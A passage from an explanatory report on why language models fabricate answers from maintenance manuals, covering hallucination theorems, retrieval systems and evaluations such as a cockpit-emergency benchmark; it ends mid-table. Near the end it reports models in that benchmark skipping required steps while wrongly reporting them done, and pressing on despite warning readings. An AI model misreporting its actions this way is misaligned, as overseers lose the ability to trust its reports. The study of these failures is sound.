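A manual is different because the organisation can train on all 10,000 values instead of a random sample. No values are then unseen, even though the formula still estimates 4%. The theorem doesn't predict errors on the 2,000 values that appear once. It uses them only to estimate how many others are missing, and the model that achieves the upper bound memorises every answer in its training data. The experiments with rewritten texts showed that real models often fail to learn a fact from a single mention, but the theorem doesn't address that weakness.

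### What happens when a model is not calibrated

Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have only been pre-trained. Pre-training tends to produce calibrated models because, if a model's favoured answers were too probable or not probable enough overall, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss, so further training tends to correct them. Later training can have other aims. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning. They warn readers not to conclude from their result that hallucination is inevitable.

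Miao and Kearns (2025) used this gap in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They deliberately miscalibrated a model so that it concentrated its probability on facts it had learned well, and it hallucinated less. The *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses the phrase "statistical pressure" towards hallucination, which fairly describes what the theorem establishes.

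Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, so the pressure toward fabricated answers presumably continues. But the result depends on the training answers. In the theorem, questions whose answer in the training data is "I don't know" don't count as singletons, and the model that achieves the upper bound gives that answer as often as it appears in the training data. If the training data used "I don't know" as the answer to every question outside the manual, the theorem would give no reason to expect a calibrated model to invent answers to those questions.

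The theorem that calibration causes errors concerns a model that produces answers in proportion to their probabilities. The confidence-threshold rule also depends on calibration, but it uses the probabilities to decide whether the model should answer at all. Under this rule, a model that gives each of 200 torque values a probability of 0.5% will decline instead of picking one.

A single manual can also contain both arbitrary facts and predictable ones. An engineer can often estimate a bolt's torque from its size and grade, so a model might learn to do so too. But size and grade would not have predicted the change from 45 to 38 Nm in Revision B, which came from a softer gasket.

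### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues make no assumption about calibration. They treat a model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that always finishes and gives one output for each input. They count it as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong. The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets:

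1. List all the models in some broad class, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. The class can be large enough to include every current language model.
2. List every possible question.
3. Write each model's answer to each question in a table.
4. Make the correct answer to question 1 differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differ from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal.

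| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **38** | 45 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 38 | **45** | 25 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 45 | **20** |
| Correct answer, by construction | 39 | 46 | 21 |

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to question n is instead chosen to differ from the answers of models 1 through n, every model gets infinitely many wrong. Model 2, for example, is wrong on question 2 and every later question. A bigger model or more training doesn't help, because the resulting model is already on the list.

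The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers to differ from the models' answers, whereas manufacturers set torque values independently of any model's output. It establishes that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't settle whether a model can be right about a particular pump.

Xu and colleagues relate their result to real models with examples of problems that are too hard to compute. One is listing every string of a given length, which takes exponentially longer as the length grows. Another is deciding whether one statement in first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. Looking up a torque requires no such computation. They acknowledge that their result doesn't explain errors on problems a model can compute, and that their theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge such as a database.

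Some later papers make stronger claims. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use a similar construction to argue that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, illustrate the argument by asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate. Any sentence it produces is wrong, and they count a refusal as a failure too, although for a fitter a refusal is very different from an invented torque value.

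Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that may decline to answer. A system that declines every question is never wrong, so the useful question is how much it can answer without error. For some infinite sets of yes-or-no questions, no program can answer them all correctly, even if it may decline all other questions. For example, if Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies to a formal theory, no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it refutes.

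The obstacle disappears where a method exists for deciding every question. Imamura's example is Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. Xu and colleagues list the same arithmetic as prone to hallucination, because the time needed to decide its questions grows too fast for current models. Both are right, since a problem can be solvable in principle and still take too long. Neither difficulty applies to a finite list of questions about a pump.

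### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suppose the most common question about a pump makes up half of all the questions people ask, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on without end. A model that answers only the first 20 correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but fewer than one in a million of the questions it receives will get a wrong answer.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough correct training data can push the probability of an error below any level above zero, whatever the correct answers are and however often people ask each question. They also prove a slightly stronger form of Xu and colleagues' theorem in the same setting, so the two results are compatible. They conclude that any practical problem with errors must come from the data or the algorithm, not from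 the diagonal argument.

Their proof uses a deliberately crude program called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every training question with its answer and returns an empty reply to anything else. This works only if the training data cover nearly everything people will ask. In the worst case, the amount of data required grows exponentially with question length. "What torque do the casing bolts need?" has 37 characters, and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 10⁵³ strings of that length.

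Nearly all of those strings are gibberish. Suzuki and colleagues show that no algorithm can manage with much less data without assumptions about how language works, but they don't suggest that a real model needs so much. A practical model must therefore rely on regularities, for example by treating two wordings as the same question. Any rule it learns for doing so can fail on a question that looks similar but has a different answer.

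*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes the number of errors from their rate in another setting. An algorithm sees examples from an unknown collection of valid strings and has to produce new ones. For some families of collections, an algorithm can bring its error rate to zero in the long run but can't stop making errors altogether. For others, no algorithm can guarantee any error rate below 100%. The paper uses these families to show that both outcomes are mathematically possible, and its theorems don't establish whether a manual belongs to either group.

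### A lookup table that never fabricates

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers can answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. If the entries are correct, it never fabricates. For the pump, the database would hold the values and procedures in Revision B.

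Xu and colleagues and Suzuki and colleagues both define a language model broadly enough to include any computable function from text to text, so the lookup table counts as one. Their theorems don't rule out a neural network learning to behave the same way.

A manual is also finite, so training can cover all of it. Kaplan and colleagues' small model learned a hundred times as many facts as there are values in the example manual, but the researchers didn't test whether it could also decline unanswerable questions.

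People who use a manual don't keep to a fixed list of questions. A fitter may ask how tight the bolts on the pump cover should be when the table has an entry only for "casing bolts". A table that returns answers only for exact matches will be useless for most real questions. A designer can add a program that finds the closest stored question, but that brings back the risk of fabricated answers. A question about the bolts that hold the pump to the floor also resembles the one about casing bolts, so the program may return 38 Nm, a figure that is in the manual but is a fabricated answer to this question.

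People also ask questions that combine several entries. Ten thousand values form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Most of these combinations make no sense as questions, but nobody can list in advance all the ones that do. The system has to derive the answers, as it does when it assembles a gasket change from three pages. A conventional program can do this reliably for combinations its designers foresaw. A language model can attempt the others, but it may invent a step.

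A table of manual entries handles questions outside the manual perfectly, because it declines any question it has no entry for. A trained model has to learn which questions the manual doesn't cover, and the manual doesn't list them. The table also can't supply facts about the present, such as the reading on the pressure gauge.

Users' wish for an answer is another obstacle. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to an admission that the system didn't know. An organisation that deploys a very cautious system will probably hear complaints, and the easiest response is to make the system answer more often.

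This explains why an organisation that could build a lookup table might still want a language model, and why the model then has to handle questions that the table would not. But fabrication is not inevitable. In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer anyone could find, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer.

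### The memory needed to reject false claims

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, respond more directly to the point that a manual is finite. They assume a finite set of arbitrary facts, all correct and all in the training data, and count every other claim as false. The model only has to recognise which claims are in the set, so it never has to guess an unseen fact. Even so, a model with limited memory does best by accepting some false claims.

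Suppose the model accepts every true fact and also accepts a share ε of the false claims. If the false claims vastly outnumber the facts, the memory it needs is at least

bits per fact ≥ log₂(1/ε)

A false acceptance rate of one in a hundred requires 6.6 bits of memory per fact, and a rate of one in a million requires 19.9. Each further halving of the rate takes one more bit per fact. As the number of plausible claims grows without limit, reducing the rate to zero would take unlimited memory unless the model also rejected all the true facts.

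Guo and Li also prove how a model assigns confidence when it makes the best use of its memory and its confidence is scored by a loss like the one in ordinary training. It gives all the facts the same high confidence, gives most false claims none, and gives the remaining false claims exactly the same confidence as the facts. No confidence threshold can separate these remaining false claims from the facts. Real models come close to this theoretical optimum but don't match it exactly.

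To test the theory, the researchers used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 2 billion weights on 10,000 facts. The facts were random 13-digit numbers in some runs and the ISBNs of real books in others. The fine-tuned models used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error levels. With a LoRA rank of four, they stored only about 0.17 bits per trained weight, compared with about 2 bits per weight for small models that the researchers trained from scratch on random strings of letters.

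In the models trained from scratch, giving more weight to recognising true facts sharply increased how often they accepted false claims. Guo and Li therefore recommend emphasising the rejection of false claims during training, which is the opposite of fine-tuning on a manual's questions and answers with no refusals.

At 20 bits each, 10,000 facts need only 25 kilobytes of memory. The memory needed is also finite whenever the set of possible claims is finite. Recording exactly which 10,000 of the 10¹³ possible 13-digit numbers are on the list takes about 31 bits per number, or 39 kilobytes in all. A database stores this easily, while a neural network has to learn it by gradually adjusting weights that also hold grammar, reasoning and everything else it has learned. Guo and Li argue that training favors this more general knowledge because it lowers the loss more, and that the last few errors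 are the hardest to remove. They note that retrieval avoids the limit by keeping the facts outside the weights.

The theory treats facts as random, so it overstates the difficulty for any part of a manual that follows a pattern. It also leaves out interference between similar facts, and that interference would make the task harder for a manufacturer with several similar pumps.

### Impossible, unlikely or costly

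Whether training could remove every fabricated answer depends on what the organisation wants the system to do.

| Requirement | Can the system avoid all fabricated answers? | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question, including those the manual doesn't cover | No, except by luck | The system has no source for some of the answers |
| Answer a fixed list of questions in fixed wording and decline the rest | Yes | A lookup table does it |
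| Never be wrong while answering every provable or refutable statement in a theory subject to Gödel's theorem | No | Proved by Imamura, but not relevant to manuals |
| Answer most reasonable questions about a finite manual, in any wording, and decline the rest | Not ruled out | No proof either way, and the trained models in the experiments still made errors |

The first requirement is impossible to meet, for a model or for a person with only the manual to go on. Most organisations want something closer to the last requirement, and none of the theorems rules it out. The statistical bound assumes a calibrated model and facts missing from its training data, and the diagonal argument assumes that the truth could be anything at all.

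Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to meet that last requirement, though this judgment rests on observation, not proof. Even the best closed-book models trained on rewritten documents made errors, and Recall Rewrite lost many true claims without removing every false one.

For each further reduction in fabricated answers, an organisation has to devote more memory to the manual, train the model more on what to reject, or accept more refusals of questions the model could have answered correctly. Keeping the facts outside the weights reduces the memory needed, but the model still has to find the right passage and follow it.

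## Answering from the current text of the manual

Retrieval lets a model answer from the current edition of a manual without further training. Retrieval greatly reduces fabricated answers, although the search can return the wrong page, and the model can misread a page even when the search is correct.

### Why weights are a poor place for a document that changes

When Revision B lowers the casing-bolt torque from 45 to 38 Nm, an editor can simply replace the figure in the manual. Nobody can do the same in a model, because no single weight holds the torque. Further training can only make the model more likely to answer 38 and less likely to answer 45, and the size of the change depends on how the user words the question.

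Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model scores the old torque, 45, higher than the new one, 38, by 4 points. If these are the only possible answers, 45 has a probability of about 98%. Training on the new page shifts the scores by 6 points in favour of 38 for questions worded like the training data, so 38 now has a probability of 88%. A question worded differently, such as one about "the bolts on the pump cover", gets only half of that shift, so 45 still leads by 1 point and remains the more likely answer, with a probability of 73%.

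An organisation that trained the model on a hundred rewritten versions of the old page would probably need about as many of the new one. It would also have to retest the model on the whole manual, because training on one new figure can change its answers about neighbouring figures.

A fitter also can't rely on the model to identify which revision an answer came from. The model can write "Revision B, page 4" after a torque value, but it predicts the citation the same way it predicts the value, so it may cite the new revision for a value from the old one.

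The old bolt torque of 45 Nm may still be right for pumps built before the change, because they may still have the harder gasket. A document store can keep both editions of the manual and record which serial numbers each one covers.

### What US aviation rules require

eCFR's *§ 43.13 Performance rules (general)* (2026) gives the United States rule on aircraft maintenance methods, section 43.13 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, as of July 2026. Under paragraph (a), anyone who maintains or alters an aircraft, engine, propeller or appliance must use the methods in "the current manufacturer's maintenance manual or Instructions for Continued Airworthiness", both written by the manufacturer. They may instead use "other methods, techniques, and practices acceptable to the Administrator" of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Section 43.16 contains an exception. Under section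 43.13(c), the methods in certain air carriers' own maintenance manuals also count as compliance unless the FAA says otherwise.

The current manual is therefore the usual source of a method, but other sources are also lawful, which matters for older aircraft. In 2010, a maintenance inspector asked the FAA what to do when the current manual no longer covered an item and he couldn't obtain the older edition. The FAA replied in *Request for Legal Interpretation* that he could use other acceptable methods, and that none of its interpretations had defined "current".

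eCFR's *§ 145.109 Equipment, materials, and data requirements* (2026) also requires repair stations' maintenance manuals, service bulletins and similar documents to be "current and accessible when the relevant work is being done". A rule published on 10 November 2026 removes this requirement from 11 January 2027, according to ARSA's *Final Rule Alleviates "Current Data" Burden*. ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, had petitioned for the change, arguing that keeping current copies of documents irrelevant to the work had no safety benefit. The rule leaves in place the duty under section 43.13 to use the current manual's methods or other acceptable ones.

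These provisions don't mention language models. But if a model gives a torque value from its weights, the mechanic has to look it up to tell whether it meets either condition.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval can go wrong as soon as the program splits the documents into passages. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant at Bosch that uses passages of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 100. A longer procedure is split across several passages, so a search might return the first four isolation steps for the pump without the gauge check. Searches also miss any text that the program can't read. Some of Bosch's key procedures are inside images, which the assistant doesn't yet handle.

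When a question arrives, a small model converts it into a list of numbers, q, as it has already done for each passage, d. The program then ranks the passages by

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Searching with this measure can match "pump cover" with a passage about the casing even though the words differ. It can also return the wrong passage, such as a general page about tightening bolts. It has trouble with product variants because the torque pages for the P20 and P21 are almost identical and get almost the same numbers.

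Keyword search distinguishes "P20" from "P21" but may miss "pump cover", so many systems combine the two rankings. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, used a common formula:

score = 1/(60 + rank by similarity) + 1/(60 + rank by keywords)

If the P20 page comes first by keywords but eighth by similarity, it scores 1/61 + 1/68, or 0.0311. A P21 page that comes second in both scores 2/62, or 0.0323, so it ranks higher. A second model then usually reorders the leading passages by processing each one together with the question, a step called reranking. This may or may not move the P20 page back above the P21 page.

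Exact matching is safer than similarity for model numbers. The Bosch assistant scores a component code 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, and uses similarity only for descriptive text. But the component counts for 15% of the total score and the fault description for 40%, so a document about the wrong component can still rank first. A filter that discards every passage about any other component would prevent this.

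The program passes only the top few passages to the model, so it may leave out one that the answer needs. In Vollmer and colleagues' study, the top five passages included 92% of the reference sections. A gasket change needs three pages of the pump manual. If each page independently had a 92% chance of being included, the model would get all three only 78% of the time.

Finally, the model has to read the text correctly. It may take a torque from the wrong row of a table, or give the 45 Nm it learned in training when the page it was given lists 38 Nm.

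### Finding the right revision

Similarity search also ignores dates. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) measured the effect with 100 questions about 34 software documents, many of them successive versions of the same text. One question was about how stable a function was in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. Ordinary retrieval returned passages from three versions, including one from version 16.20.2 that described the function as due for removal.

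The team's own method stores a version number with every passage. A language model identifies the version named in the question, and the program searches only that version. On the 20 questions that depended on a particular version, this raised accuracy from 55% to 100%. Over all 100 questions, the method scored 90%, against 58% for ordinary retrieval and 64% for GraphRAG, which links related concepts but not successive versions. With the weakest language model, accuracy rose much less, from 47% to 55%.

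The method also compares successive versions to find changes that the release notes don't mention. It answered six of the ten questions about such changes, while the other two methods answered at most one. A manufacturer could use the same comparison to find a torque value that changed but isn't in the revision list.

Adding a version doesn't require reprocessing the old ones, so updates take little processing. But the researchers designed both the method and the test, and 20 questions are too few to show that the method never picks the wrong version. Fitters tend to ask about "the pump" without naming a revision. The system then needs the serial number, or at least a rule for choosing an edition.

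### The Bosch maintenance test

Zhang and colleagues tested their assistant on 26 maintenance queries from six production stations. The assistant represents each query and each maintenance record as a small graph of linked facts, such as the station, the component and the symptom, and looks for the closest match. The baseline used ordinary similarity search with reranking.

| System | Right document first | Right document in the top three |
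|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| Graph retrieval without reranking | 18 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Graph retrieval with reranking | 25 of 26 | 26 of 26 |

The full system put the right document first for nine queries on which the baseline didn't, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally good, all nine differences would favor the same system only about once in 256 tests. So the improvement is probably real, at least for queries like these.

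The size of the difference is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.1% to 99.3% for the full system and from 42.5% to 77.6% for the baseline. The full system's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 140 to nearly 1 in 5. A fault that affects 1 query in 100 has a 77% chance of not appearing in 26 queries, so the test could easily miss it. The experts also built the queries from documents that contained the answers, so the test doesn't show what happens when no document contains the answer.

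It also doesn't establish that the graph caused the improvement. Without reranking, graph retrieval beat the baseline by only two queries, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the other components separately.

Finding the right document didn't guarantee a right answer. An expert rated the answers to 23 of the queries from 0 to 3. The full system earned 84.1% of the possible points. The baseline earned 44.9%, even though its top three results nearly always included the right document.

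The assistant has also been in use on a production line for eight months. Users flagged 529 of its 10,664 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong. The error rate is therefore at least 3.75%, and it could be much higher because nobody checked the answers that users didn't flag.

### Training a model to use the supplied text

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to answer from supplied passages and to decline when they don't contain the answer. The training examples include the passages, so the model doesn't have to memorise the manual. The BMW models, by contrast, were trained on questions and answers alone.

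*RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) tested this with facts that entered Wikipedia after the models' training ended, so the models had to rely on the passages in their prompts. About half of the prompts included the passage with the answer. The rest included only similar passages, as happens when a search misses the right page or the manual doesn't cover the question. An answer counted as hallucinated if the passages didn't support it.

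The researchers compared an untrained Llama 2 model with two versions fine-tuned using LoRA. One learned to reproduce reference answers. The other trained together with a detector, a small network that reads the model's internal state at a middle layer and estimates whether each token is unsupported. Its loss was

loss = L_text + λ × L_detector

L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_detector is high when the detector misjudges a token, and λ was 1. The second term also changes the LoRA matrices, which pushes the model to represent supported and unsupported text differently.

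In the table, "supplied" means the prompt contained the answer. The separate refusal rates are calculated from the published accuracy and overall refusal rates.

| Model and training | Hallucinated: all | Supplied | Not supplied | Refused: all | Supplied | Not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, untrained | 57% | 43% | 71% | 23% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 2, reference answers | 44% | 61% | 27% | 67% | 58% | 75% |
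| Llama 2, with detector | 13% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 4% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6% | 8% | 3% | 45% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, with detector | 4% | 6% | 2% | 47% | 1% | 92% |

A perfect model would refuse half of the prompts. Training on reference answers reduced the overall hallucination rate, but mainly by making the model refuse more often, including on 58% of the questions it could have answered. It answered the other 42%, yet 61% of its replies to these questions were marked as hallucinated, so some of the refusals must have been marked that way too. Presumably, saying that a passage lacked an answer it contained counted as a false claim.

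The version with the detector did far better, since it refused mostly when it should. But the detector may not explain all of the difference, because it needs examples of hallucinated text to learn from, so the two versions probably trained on different answers. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the hallucinations, and one person checked a sample of 100.

Choosing a newer model mattered more than either kind of training. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B hallucinated on only 5.6% of the prompts, even though it is smaller than Llama 2. The detector reduced this to 3.6%. An organisation should therefore test a current model with retrieval before paying to train one.

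Palnikov and Gavrilova (2026) found a more modest benefit in *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation*. They wrote or checked 5,144 question-and-answer pairs about Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. They trained 20 LoRA versions of two Llama models, with two retrieved passages in each training example, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the words of each answer matched the reference.

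The best version of the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.597, up by 0.056 and about level with the 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning, which scored 0.595. As judged by another language model, LoRA also raised the share of answers well supported by the passages by five to eight percentage points. The best version reached 82.5%, so more than one in six of its answers still lacked good support.

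Palnikov and Gavrilova then sorted 100 imperfect answers by cause, 50 from the best-scoring version of each Llama model. In 53, the model failed to reproduce an exact command, setting or version number. Another 24 answers were incomplete, 19 followed a failed search, and 4 claimed too much. If the questions were about a pump manual, the largest group would include answers with wrong torque values and part numbers.

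Their results are weak evidence about the search itself. The top-scoring model got the same score, to three decimal places, with five different search methods, which suggests that the choice of method hardly affected performance on the test.

### The same models with and without a clinical guideline

Vollmer and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval most directly, by giving five models the same 50 questions with and without access to the source document, the 156-page German guideline on oral cavity cancer. Claude Sonnet 5, which wasn't one of the models tested, judged the answers without being told which model or condition produced them. It counted an answer as hallucinated if the answer contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or contained made-up details.

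| Model | Hallucinated without the guideline | Hallucinated with it | Accuracy gain (scale of 1 to 5) | Grounded citations with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | 0.36 | 65% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | 0.94 | 52% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | 0.86 | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | 0.72 | 59% |
| GPT-5-chat | 28% | 4% | 0.30 | 89% |

Overall, hallucinated answers fell from 42% to 4%, or from about 106 to 10 of the 250 answers. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on average, though the gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance. The average answer length fell from 484 words to 264. On 20 questions about a second guideline, the hallucination rate fell from 40% to 4%.

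The size of the reduction depends on who marks the answers. In an earlier round, surgeons flagged only 1% to 10% of the answers from four of these models without the guideline, and 7% of those from a GPT-5 system that had it. The researchers later removed the citations and had experts mark the answers again, but the experts could still tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used the guideline. The judge's marks agreed closely with the experts', but the judge may have shared their bias towards answers that used the guideline.

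Vollmer and colleagues also bypassed the search and gave DeepSeek the correct section, and it produced no hallucinated answers. It had produced only one with the ordinary search, so this is weak evidence about how many errors a perfect search would prevent.

Both the retrieved text and the reference answers came from the March 2021 edition, so a model that repeated an outdated recommendation from it would have scored full marks. Retrieval keeps answers current only if someone updates the document store.

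### What a citation guarantees

If the retrieval program attaches the citation, the user knows that the cited passage exists and that the model received it. The user can't be sure of even that much if the model writes the citation itself, because it can invent a page number as easily as a torque value.

The grounded citations in the table point to a place in the passages the model received. Qwen3 scored 51% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 89%, yet both hallucinated in 4% of their answers. A usable citation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a right answer.

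The cited passage may not support the answer, may come from the manual for another pump, or may leave out something essential. For example, page 9 of the pump manual explains how to replace the gasket but not how to isolate the pump. A citation still makes errors easier to find if the reader opens the page.

Software can make some of these checks. It can confirm that the cited page belongs to the right pump and revision, and that the figure in the answer appears there. But if a fitter asks what torque to use on the bolts that hold the pump to the floor, and the model replies "38 Nm (Revision B, page 4)", the answer passes the software's checks even though page 4 is about the casing bolts.

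## Answers that depend on the equipment as it is now

Even an up-to-date manual doesn't contain the answer to "Can I loosen the casing bolts now?", because the pump may be isolated at nine and back under pressure at ten. A model can answer such a question reliably only if it receives information about the equipment's current state, and even then it may misread the information or act on it wrongly.

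### The lowest possible error rate without a reading

Suppose a model receives the same question, word for word, whatever the condition of the pump. Its answer then can't depend on that condition. It may pick "yes" or "no" at random, but the pick has no connection with the pump in front of the fitter. Its chance of being right is

P(right) = Σₐ P(model answers a) × P(a is the right answer)

This is a weighted average of the chances that each possible answer is right, so it can't exceed the largest of them:

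error rate ≥ 1 − maxₐ P(a is the right answer)

If every state of the equipment has a different answer, the limit is one minus the probability of the most likely state. If several states share an answer, their probabilities are added together first. Each of the pump's five steps can be complete or incomplete, which makes 32 combinations, and the answer is "no" for 31 of them.

Suppose the pump is fully isolated four times out of five when a fitter asks. A model that can't check the pump and always answers "yes" is wrong 20% of the time, and no other way of choosing between "yes" and "no" does better. A model that has learned the odds and answers "yes" at random 80% of the time is wrong 32% of the time, because it wrongly answers "yes" in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases and wrongly answers "no" in another 16%.

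The argument holds regardless of the model's size, training or calibration. Fine-tuning on ten thousand maintenance records could teach a model that the pump is usually isolated, which might bring its error rate down to 20% but no further. Retrieving Revision B doesn't help, because page 7 lists the steps without recording whether anyone has done them.

The two kinds of error also differ in the harm they do. Over 100 questions, a model that always answers "yes" would send 20 fitters to open a pump that isn't isolated. Always answering "no" puts nobody at risk, but it is wrong 80 times, and fitters would soon ignore the model. Under the threshold rule for declining, a model that needs to be 95% sure shouldn't answer "yes" when it is only 80% sure.

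The probabilities in the formula are conditional on everything in the question. If the fitter supplies the information missing from the manual by adding that the gauge reads 3 bar, the chance that the pump is isolated drops to almost nothing, and a model can answer "no" with confidence.

### Asking for a reading or answering conditionally

The limit applies only to unconditional answers. A model trained only on text can reply, "Only if all five isolation steps are complete, so check that the gauge reads zero," which is correct whatever the state of the pump. It could also ask for the gauge reading before answering.

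A conditional answer is enough when the rule is short and the person asking can check each condition, as a fitter standing beside the pump can check the valves and the gauge. Conditional answers work less well when the right action depends on several checks. If a pump won't start and four yes-or-no checks affect what to do next, there are up to 16 cases, too many for one useful reply. Asking about the checks one at a time takes only four questions.

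Neither reply helps much if the person can't see the equipment, or if the model operates the equipment itself and nobody is there to check the condition. A reading can also go out of date. If someone reopens a valve after the fitter reports zero pressure, an answer based on that report is wrong.

Some systems are designed to have a person observe the equipment. Stanford University (2026) describes an iPad cockpit assistant that retrieves the relevant information after the pilot notices a problem. Its developer tested it in a simulator and took it into the cockpit of a Learjet 25.

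However, models don't reliably ask for clarification when they should. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested this with vision-language models, which accept images as well as text and can plan a robot's actions. They paired 1,250 photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as moving "the wooden block" when there were several on the table, or turning off a monitor that was already off. They counted both declining and asking for clarification as abstaining.

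The best of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. Across all six, models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object was missing but only 2.6% when several objects fitted the description; they usually picked one instead. Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason made it abstain less often, perhaps because it found more ways around the problem.

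When the prompt explicitly presented abstaining as an option, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate on a sample of 1,000 tasks rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding examples raised Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's rate from 18.2% to 93.6%. But every task in the benchmark calls for abstention, so these figures don't show whether the models also began to decline tasks they should have carried out. An organisation that wants its model to ask for the gauge reading should instruct it to do so, then test it on questions that need a reading and questions that don't.

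### Aircraft emergencies with live readings

A model that has the readings can give a flat answer, but it still has to use them properly. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AeroCopilotBench* by putting 12 models in a simulated cockpit. The simulation covers two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180 Seminole. They wrote 73 tasks from the aircraft's handbook procedures for emergencies such as engine failures, fires and electrical faults.

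A human captain is assumed to fly the aircraft while the model works the systems. The model can list the controls, read an instrument, set a switch or lever, and submit the procedure as complete. It can also look up weather, regulations and performance data. It can't directly read or set certain facts, such as whether the engine is on fire. These change only after the model has taken the right actions, and the instrument readings then change too.

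The tasks have 259 safety constraints in total. For example, the model mustn't let outside air into the cabin before an electrical fire is out, or let the Piper's speed fall below 56 knots with one engine stopped. A run succeeds only if the model reaches every goal without breaking any constraint. Breaking a constraint fails the run even if the model later corrects the setting.

The models had no emergency checklist. They had instructions to recall the procedures from their own knowledge and not to ask the captain clarifying questions. Each model attempted each task three times, for 219 runs each. The table gives results for seven of the 12 models.

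| Model | Runs that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded all three times | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.1% | 28.8% | 96.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 28.3% | 12.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

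GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were concentrated in certain tasks. It succeeded all three times on 53.4% of tasks, compared with the roughly 38% (0.726³) expected if it had the same 72.6% chance of success on every task. It succeeded in 97% of runs on Piper engine failures in flight, but in only 8% of runs on Piper engine fires.

The safety figures look better than the success figures partly because a model can avoid most forbidden actions by doing too little. Of the 1,604 failed runs across all the models, two-thirds achieved the most important goals but left something else undone. Only 20 completed the task but failed solely because of a safety violation.

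Yuan and colleagues haven't published results for the Gemini 4 and Claude models that now lead Artificial Analysis' rankings, and apparently nobody else has either. Newer models would probably do better, but the types of failure suggest that greater general ability won't fix them all.

### Sensible actions that the handbook rules out

The researchers read all 557 failed runs of four models that showed their reasoning: Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-122B. They sorted the failures into six types:

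- The model never performed or mentioned a required step in any run of that scenario.
- It gave a reason for an action that conflicts with the handbook.
- It read an instrument that showed a problem, but carried on or submitted anyway.
- It listed a step and then skipped it, or wrongly reported having done it.
- It left out a step that it had performed in another run, or changed a correct setting to a wrong one, with no visible reason.
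- It misinterpreted a reading or an instruction.

Unexplained inconsistencies accounted for 54.4% of failed runs, and reasoned departures from the handbook for 39.1%. The departures are especially relevant to manuals because the reasons models give for them sound right. At least three of the four models gave each of the reasons below.

| Emergency | What the models did | Their reason | What the handbook requires |
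|---|---|---|---|
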